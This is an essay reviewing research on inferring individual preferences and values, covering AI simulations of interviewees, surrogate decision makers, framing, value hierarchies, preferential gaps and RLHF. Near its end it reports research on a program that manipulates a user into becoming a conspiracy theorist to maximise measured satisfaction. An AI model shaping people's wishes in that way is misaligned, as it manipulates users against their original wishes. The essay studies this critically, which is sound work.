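*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) objects that earlier methods estimate a single value for each weight without measuring how uncertain it is. The harm from adapting to five comparisons also supports this objection. If Ben happens to pick the longer reply four times out of five, a program that ignores this uncertainty will mistake chance for a preference for longer replies.

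### Two-hour interviews

An interview provides much more information about a person than a dozen comparisons. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

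On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes, the model gave the participant's answer 69% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 81% of the time. The researchers divide the first figure by the second and report an accuracy of 85%. When the model had only demographic details, accuracy on this measure was 71%, so the interview added 14 percentage points. When the researchers removed four fifths of each transcript at random, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy was still 79%, so most of that gain remained.

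An observer could predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to each yes-or-no question 90% of the time. They will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, because either answer may be the unusual one. An observer who always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. The 85% may therefore make the model look closer to perfect than it is.

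With the interviews, the model also predicted personality test results better than behaviour in economic games, in which people decide how to share money or whether to trust a stranger. The correlation between the model's and the participants' results, again adjusted for the participants' own consistency, was 0.80 for the personality tests and 0.66 for the games.

A later study, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It simulated people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and compared the simulations with the same people's behaviour in 19 new studies. Over 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the two was only about 0.2.

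The two results measure different things, which makes them easier to reconcile. An observer can often predict a person's answer to a survey question because most people give the same one. A correlation across people measures how well the observer can predict how their answers differ, so shared answers don't raise it. The new studies also tested the simulated people in situations that differed from the original questions, so the observer had to apply what it knew to a new context.

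### Patients who can't say what they want

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors in many countries ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients who could still speak said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and relatives or other representatives guessed their answers. The guesses were right only 68% of the time, though relatives have often known the patient for decades. The guesses were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

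Decades of data about one person can be of little use for predicting a treatment choice, because most of the data concern other matters. A daughter may know what her father likes for breakfast, which football team he supports and how he votes, without ever having seen him choose whether to go on a ventilator.

Population data predict individual patients' treatment preferences surprisingly well. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment in a certain situation, predicting refusal for everyone is right 70% of the time. *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time* (Houts et al., 2002) found that predictions based on what most patients wanted were about as accurate as relatives' predictions. In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed surveying many people to build a "patient preference predictor" that would use characteristics such as age, sex and religion.

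Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, objects that statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of evidence for deciding a patient's treatment. Suppose a hospital stops treating Ben because 80% of men his age would want it to. The prediction that Ben would want this too may well be right, but it isn't based on anything he did or said.

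Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) try to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They propose further training a language model on an individual patient's data, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions, to predict what the patient would choose. De Font-Reaulx cites the proposal as an interesting use of statistical prediction.

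The proposal has not shown that material such as a patient's emails contains the necessary information. Most people's emails reveal little about whether they would want a ventilator. A language model could substitute what people usually want and express it in the patient's style, and the family might then mistake this population estimate for the patient's own view. The system would need to be tested on people who can still state their wishes, including people whose wishes are unusual.

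Such a test also needs to allow for people changing their minds. Auriemma and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies that had asked people about their wishes more than once. In 17 of them, more than 70% of people kept the same preferences. Still, many people's answers on one day would be a poor guide to what they want later.

### When circumstances or wording change the choice

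A single circumstance can change what most people do. In Darley and Batson's 1973 experiment *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, theology students walked past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those who had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. An observer who saw only the second group might have concluded that the students cared little about strangers. The experiment had only 40 participants, and it doesn't show whether the hurried students valued helping less at that moment or hardly noticed the man.

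The wording of a question can also change the answer. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients survive each treatment, and others read how many die. The facts were the same, since 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths. Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths.

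At least a quarter of these people would therefore have answered differently if they had read the other version. It isn't clear which answer an observer should record as their true preference. The observer could treat the wording as an eleventh circumstance, which doubles the number of cases to 2,048, and predict their answers that way, but still wouldn't know which answer a doctor should follow. An observer who asks everyone in the same words won't notice the problem, because people may answer consistently as long as the wording stays the same.

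### Asking instead of watching

Asking people what they prefer can still save a lot of observation. Suppose someone who prefers the beach says so 90% of the time, and someone who prefers the café says "the beach" 10% of the time. If Ben says "the beach", the odds that he prefers it rise by a factor of 9. At β = 1, about two visits provide as much evidence. These figures are illustrative, and the number of visits that one answer can replace depends on how honest the answers are.

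The main advantage of asking is that the observer can choose what to ask about. Shenfeld and colleagues' program searches for pairs of replies where the weights still possible give the most conflicting predictions of the person's choice. If it has already estimated how much Ben likes brevity, but not how much he likes formality, it shows him two equally short replies that differ in formality. In their simulation, 15 chosen comparisons were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

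*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) combines the two sources of data. A robot first learns from a person's teaching, then identifies the features that the teaching left unclear and asks about them. For example, if Ben always takes a bus that is both quiet and cheap, the robot can't tell from watching him which quality he cares about, but it could find out by asking about a quiet but expensive bus. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes how an observer can use Bayes' rule to combine a person's demonstrations, corrections to a robot and stated preferences.

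The observer can also ask people why they prefer one object to another. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking which features they prefer as well as which object. An answer about a feature can apply to every object that has it. The paper notes that this doesn't always work, because someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

Someone's reasons can be very informative if they are relevant to the decision. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. Each question had two replies, one written to meet these criteria and one written to avoid them. Without information about the person, the best reward model picked the right reply at most 76% of the time. Human judges who had the criteria rated how well each reply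 met them on a scale from 1 to 5. The replies written to meet the criteria averaged about 4.9, and the others about 1.5. A large gap was expected because the researchers had generated the replies from the criteria. Each list also covered only one question.

General statements of what someone wants seem to be less useful than a few comparisons. PRISM participants wrote instructions for how a language model should answer them. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulation of these participants, replies that followed the instructions beat ordinary replies 62% of the time, compared with 77% for replies based on just five comparisons.

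Ryan and colleagues also found only a modest connection between what people said they wanted and what their choices suggested. An AI judge compared descriptions inferred from PRISM users' choices with the users' own statements. It found a strong match for 56% of users, compared with about 47% when the descriptions were paired with statements by random other users.

Asking which circumstances matter could reduce the 3,072 choices much further. Suppose the observer asks Ben about each of the ten circumstances, and he correctly says that only his mother's health, his sister's plans and the cost make a difference. These three circumstances make eight cases. Three choices in each case, plus the ten questions, come to 34 observations.

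The saving depends on Ben knowing the answer before he has lived through the situation. If he leaves out his own health because he has never been ill, the observer will combine the choices he makes when well with those he makes when ill. It may then predict that he will look after his mother at home when he is too ill to do so.

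## Whether the structure of values can replace missing data

Ben has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, so no record of his behaviour shows how he would feel about one. Most strangers could still predict that he wouldn't want one there. De Font-Reaulx uses this example to introduce what he calls the value generalization problem, which is how to predict the value a person places on outcomes they have never shown an attitude toward. He proposes that an observer can infer many of these values from the person's other values, much as IRL infers values from actions. If this works, knowing how values depend on one another could replace a lot of missing data about individuals.

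### Values that nobody has acted on

According to de Font-Reaulx, a person has a value about an outcome if they would judge it good or bad if they encountered it. People therefore have values about things they have never thought of, and their words and actions reveal only some of their values. An observer could get every revealed value right and still be wrong about the rest.

The problem grows with the observer's power. A program that picks the next song only has to estimate how people value songs. A machine that could change a country's food supply would have to estimate how people value a far wider range of outcomes, including disasters that have never happened.

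De Font-Reaulx gives two reasons why statistical predictions like Spotify's won't work for values in general. First, he doubts they can handle highly personal circumstances, which recur too rarely to supply the data they need. High earners may be more likely to prefer opera to country music, but no such correlation settles whether Ben should move his mother into a care home. Second, some outcomes have no precedent, such as a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe.

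Whether an outcome has a precedent depends on how the observer describes it. A scorpion species that biologists discover next year will have no precedent as a species, but many people have met venomous animals, so a statistical method that describes outcomes by features such as venom can make a prediction about it. The lack of precedent is a serious problem for a system that needs records of each separate outcome, but less serious for a language model trained on text in which people explain why they fear venom.

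### Inferring one value from another

De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, because it could injure him and he presumably cares about his health. Avoiding the scorpion has instrumental value, which comes from what it leads to. Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain.

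His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. He gives this formula for the value of an outcome o that affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

V(o) is the total value of o to the person, and r(o) is its intrinsic value. The impact of o on x is the difference between what the person can expect with o and without it:

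Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x | o) + V(not x) · P(not x | o)] − [V(x) · P(x | not o) + V(not x) · P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what would happen if somebody brought o about. Suppose Miriam notices that vaccinated people catch flu more often because frail people get the vaccine first. This correlation shouldn't lower the vaccine's value to her, since the vaccine doesn't cause the extra cases.

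Here is the formula with invented numbers. Flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 5% with the vaccine and 15% without it. The injection itself is worth −2.

1. With the vaccine, she can expect 5% of −100, which is −5.
2. Without it, she can expect 15% of −100, which is −15.
3. The impact is −5 − (−15) = 10.
4. Adding the −2 for the injection makes the vaccination worth 8.

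If Miriam learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to 0 and the vaccination is worth −2, so she should stop having it.

An observer can also work backwards from a person's choice to her values. Suppose the observer sees Miriam have the injection and knows everything except how bad flu is for her. The injection itself is worth −2 to her and lowers her risk of flu by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a tenth of the harm of flu is more than 2. Flu must therefore be worth less than −20 to her. The observer can now predict how she would value things she has never encountered. For example, a nasal spray that lowers her risk by 5 points and causes no discomfort must be worth more than 1 to her.

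The limit of −20 assumes that Miriam never makes mistakes. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and flu is worth only −10 to her, she will still have the injection 27% of the time. The chance that she would have it three years in a row is only 2%, so a few years of records would make the inference much more reliable.

The sum can also count an outcome twice when one outcome leads to another. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and −60 of that comes from missing a holiday. An observer who lists flu at −100 and the missed holiday at −60 counts the holiday twice and values the vaccination at 14. If the observer counts only what each is worth in itself, −40 for the illness and −60 for the missed holiday, the value is 8 again.

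### The same calculation with a reward function

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected such inferences because of how they represent values. A utility function, in the economist's sense, ranks outcomes by how much a person prefers them. It can show that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. An IRL observer who sees her have the injection might conclude that being vaccinated is itself rewarding and give it a reward of 8. The observer would then expect her to keep having injections even after she learns she is immune, and would not know what she thinks of the nasal spray.

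But a Markov decision process can already represent the better explanation. The observer gives flu a reward of −100 and the injection −2, and puts the risks into the transition probabilities. Without discounting, the injection has a Q of −2 − 5 = −7 and going without it has a Q of −15, a difference of 8, which matches de Font-Reaulx's V. He accepts that model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans with a model of the world, can express his point.

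The observer therefore already has the necessary mathematics. But a reward of 8 for being vaccinated and a reward of −100 for flu explain Miriam's choice equally well, so the observer also needs a reason to prefer the second. A prior could provide one by favouring reward functions in which a few basic rewards determine the value of everything else. Such a prior would reflect the fact that hardly anyone enjoys an injection for its own sake. The observer could also wait to see what Miriam does once she knows that she is immune. De Font-Reaulx knew of no Bayesian IRL method that used such a hierarchy of values. His paper offers an argument and a formula but no experiment, so it is unknown how much data the approach would save.

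### Desires that depend on other desires

Jara-Ettinger also finds plain reward functions too simple, because they don't show where rewards come from or how desires depend on one another. Someone may enjoy coffee only after eating, or mainly in the morning. They may like coffee with sugar but neither alone, or like coffee and milk but not together. A trip to a café can have several causes, such as the coffee, the company of friends and a meeting that rules out a better café further away. Jara-Ettinger points out that actions alone don't reveal how many rewards and costs lie behind them. He concludes that the observer needs strong prior knowledge of what people usually want, what matters in which context, and what this particular person cares about.

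A reward function can express some of these conditions if each state includes enough of the past. If the state records whether Ben has eaten, coffee can have one reward before breakfast and another after it. But each yes-or-no fact added to the state doubles the number of states, just as each circumstance doubled the number of cases in Ben's decision about the care home.

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) models complex desires as simple ones joined by "and", "or" and "then". An agent might want either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone. The model works out every sequence of steps that would fulfil a desire and assumes that the agent usually picks the best one. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the desire from the agent's path, with a prior that favours desires with shorter descriptions.

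Suppose an agent visits place A and then place C. If it wants to visit both in any order, and both orders are equally easy, it will choose this order half the time. If it wants to visit A before C, it will always choose this order. One such trip therefore doubles the odds that the order matters, and two identical trips multiply them by four. The researchers found that people, like the model, were more convinced that the order mattered after watching the same trip twice.

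In the experiment, 33 people watched an agent on one or two days in 19 scenes and rated three possible desires for each scene. Their ratings correlated at 0.92 with the full model, and at 0.80 with a simpler one that favoured short descriptions but didn't account for how the agent chooses among ways to fulfil a desire. The three desires were always those with the highest probability under the full model, so the result doesn't show whether people would have thought of them unaided. The agents also knew their whole environment, and there were only three places to visit.

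The number of possible desires grows quickly with the number of places. If a desire can involve one place, or two different places joined by one of the three words, there are 15 possible desires with three places and 1,128 with 24. An observer who allows for composed desires therefore depends more on a good prior. Knowledge of the environment can help, because how the world works often determines the order within a desire. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues give the example of a water gun, which someone has to fill, then pump, then fire. An observer who knows how water guns work doesn't have to learn this order by watching.

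### What the observer still has to find out

De Font-Reaulx's method requires knowing what a person believes as well as what they value. The limit of −20 for Miriam's flu holds only if she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 15% to 5%. The table shows what her choice would imply if she believed something else.

| What Miriam thinks the vaccine does to her risk | If she has the injection, flu is worth | If she refuses it, flu is worth |
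|---|---|---|
| Lowers it from 15% to 0% | Less than −13 | More than −13 |
| Lowers it from 15% to 5% | Less than −20 | More than −20 |
| Lowers it from 15% to 14% | Less than −200 | More than −200 |
| Has no effect | Unknown, and she has some other reason | Unknown |

The limit also depends on how much she dislikes needles. If the injection is worth −9 to her instead of −2, the limit in the second row changes from −20 to −90. An observer who knows neither her beliefs nor her feelings about needles learns very little from her choice about how much she dislikes flu.

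Baker and colleagues showed that an observer can infer beliefs and desires together from an agent's path, but only in a small setting with few possibilities. Jara-Ettinger suggests that people make the task easier by assuming that others mostly share their beliefs. If Sally takes a sip from a coffee cup and spits it out, an observer infers that she didn't know it contained leftover wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. This assumption greatly reduces the data needed, but it is least reliable where people disagree about facts, as they often do about vaccines.

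An observer still needs separate evidence about a person's intrinsic values. Suppose that 1,000 outcomes matter to Ben only through their effects on 10 things he values for their own sake. The observer has to learn 10 values instead of 1,000, but also up to 10,000 beliefs about how each outcome affects each of the 10 things. If Ben's beliefs are roughly accurate, the observer can take them from data about the environment instead of data about Ben. This would usually help, because an observer can use the same environment data, such as medical facts, for many people.

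The structure of values reduces the data needed only if intrinsic values are few, and de Font-Reaulx doesn't show that they are. His list of things people value includes burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool. An observer who knows everything about Ben's health, comfort and friendships may still not know which football team he wants to win. Many values are instrumental, but the rest may still be numerous or hard to guess.

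When values conflict, the observer also has to know how much each one matters. Suppose a care home would lower the chance that Ben's mother has a serious fall from 30% to 10%, but raise the chance that she is lonely from 20% to 50%. If a fall is worth −100 to Ben and her loneliness −50, moving her is worth 20 − 15 = 5. If her loneliness is instead worth −80, moving her is worth 20 − 24 = −4. An observer could know all the probabilities, and that Ben wants to prevent both falls and loneliness, and still be unable to predict his decision.

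The scorpion is an easy case with hardly any conflict, because a scorpion in the bedroom threatens something nearly everyone values and offers most people nothing in return. The prediction about Macron's cousin also relies on population data, since de Font-Reaulx has to know that people generally care about their health. He goes beyond statistics by applying this knowledge to an outcome for which he has no records. The prediction would fail for a cousin who breeds scorpions, and only data about him would reveal that he does.

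De Font-Reaulx argues that the same reasoning covers unprecedented catastrophes, because they would destroy things that people care about more fundamentally. The argument is convincing about whether people want to avoid a catastrophe, but a machine couldn't infer from it how much risk they would accept in exchange for, say, a cure for cancer, which again depends on weights.

De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who smokes only because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether a machine should help them get cigarettes. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 5 to them and serious illness is worth −100. If they think smoking raises their risk of illness by 1 percentage point, smoking is worth 4 to them. If they knew that it really raises the risk by 20 points, it would be worth −15. An observer who knows the structure of their values can calculate both numbers,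 which a record of their preferences alone doesn't allow, but the calculation doesn't show whether the machine should help.

### When there may be no value to recover

So far, we have assumed that Ben places a fixed value on the care home, even if nobody knows it yet. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that this is true of many human choices. Like de Font-Reaulx, they think that preferences come from something more basic, and that an observer has to know a person's reasons to predict how they will judge new options. But they think people construct preferences from those reasons, and that the reasons sometimes don't determine which option a person prefers.

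Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and yet not find them equally good. They call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 which found that people have incomplete preferences.

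An observer who uses a reward function can easily misread such a gap. Suppose Ben is torn between the two countries, and someone offers him an extra €100 to move. If he valued the options exactly equally, the money should decide it. If he is still torn, a Boltzmann observer may conclude that he hardly cares about €100, although he would walk across town to save that much on a washing machine. More observations of such choices won't reveal the missing number. This differs from the earlier identifiability problems, where a true reward function existed but the data couldn't single it out.

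Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Ben first evaluates each option separately by each of his values, such as his mother's safety and her independence. He then tries to weigh these values against one another, in a way that depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. Finally, he acts on whatever ranking results. If Ben settles the weights only in the second stage, an observer who knows his values and beliefs beforehand can't calculate his choice without also knowing how he weighs values in this kind of situation.

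De Font-Reaulx could reply that his picture is supported by the large body of neuroscience he cites, which explains motivation by calculations of expected value in a common currency. This research doesn't by itself refute the objection, because the brain could use a common currency at the moment of choice and still set the exchange rates differently each time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that the objection applies less to choices such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually weigh their values and a reward function may be adequate. But they doubt that a reward function learned in such a narrow context would hold in others. Researchers often overlook these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on their critique, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied on preferences instead.

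### Telling real preferences from improvised answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's ratings or comparisons of its replies. In their view, some answers reflect genuine preferences, some reflect preferences people form on the spot, and some reflect no preference. They cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time.

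Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings, predict what the person does, and fit the person's related attitudes. Checking that a preference holds over time and across wordings takes more data from the individual. An observer who asks Ben about the care home in two wordings on two occasions needs four answers instead of one. The fit with related attitudes supports de Font-Reaulx's view, since it suggests that genuine preferences have a structure an observer can learn from.

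Even consistent answers can mislead if people understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently for years, but an observer who treats their answers as ratings of the same quality will wrongly conclude that they disagree about its value.

When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The first figure shows that the result can depend heavily on whose answers count as preferences. It doesn't by itself show how many of the original verdicts were wrong, because removing any group of raters would reverse some close votes.

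Inconsistent answers can still contain information. If Ben prefers the care home in 75% of his conversations about it, an observer can treat this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often reasonable when the variation comes from Ben giving weight to different good reasons. They object to doing so when the variation comes from the wording or order of the options, or when he has no preference at all.

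### When values change

Genuine values can change too, which limits how much an observer can learn from old records. Suppose one of Ben's tastes has a 20% chance of changing each year. A record from five years ago then has only a 33% chance of reflecting his present taste, and one from ten years ago an 11% chance. The time since the last change averages only about five years, however long the observer has watched him.

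Some of these changes are only changes in belief, and here de Font-Reaulx's approach has an advantage. If Miriam stops having flu injections because she has learned that she is immune, her preference for the injection has reversed, but having flu would be as bad for her as before. An observer that stores only her preferences has to start again, while one that knows why she stopped can keep most of what it has learned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences based on better information as a partial solution to changing preferences. This solution doesn't cover people who deliberately take up a new way of life, adapt to oppression or become addicted, because their later values aren't simply better informed than their earlier ones.

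The observer may also cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user whom a program can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Seeing conspiracy theories is worth −100 to him at first, but 100 once he believes them. Showing him such theories three times is therefore worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing is worth 0. A program that maximises his total satisfaction, judged by his values at each moment, will convert him, although he would originally have wanted it not to.

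Always following the original preferences isn't a safe rule either. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy thoughts. The chatbot might keep encouraging thoughts he would otherwise have come to question.

The numbers for the conspiracy theorist would also fit a program that gets a reluctant man to exercise until he loves it, which many people would welcome. So even perfect knowledge of what a person wants before and after a change can't show which set of wants should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding this, and each either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that it often recommended doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success is measured by whether people get what they say they want, a system that respects people's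 wishes looks the same as one that has shaped those wishes to suit itself.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count when someone changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant instead of maximising a person's preferences. It would stay uncertain about what the person wants, recognise that some choices are hard, and leave those to them. For Ben, such an assistant could estimate how a care home would affect his mother's safety, her company and his work, and let him weigh these effects. It would still need good data on care homes and some idea of what he cares about, but not enough data on Ben to predict his decision.
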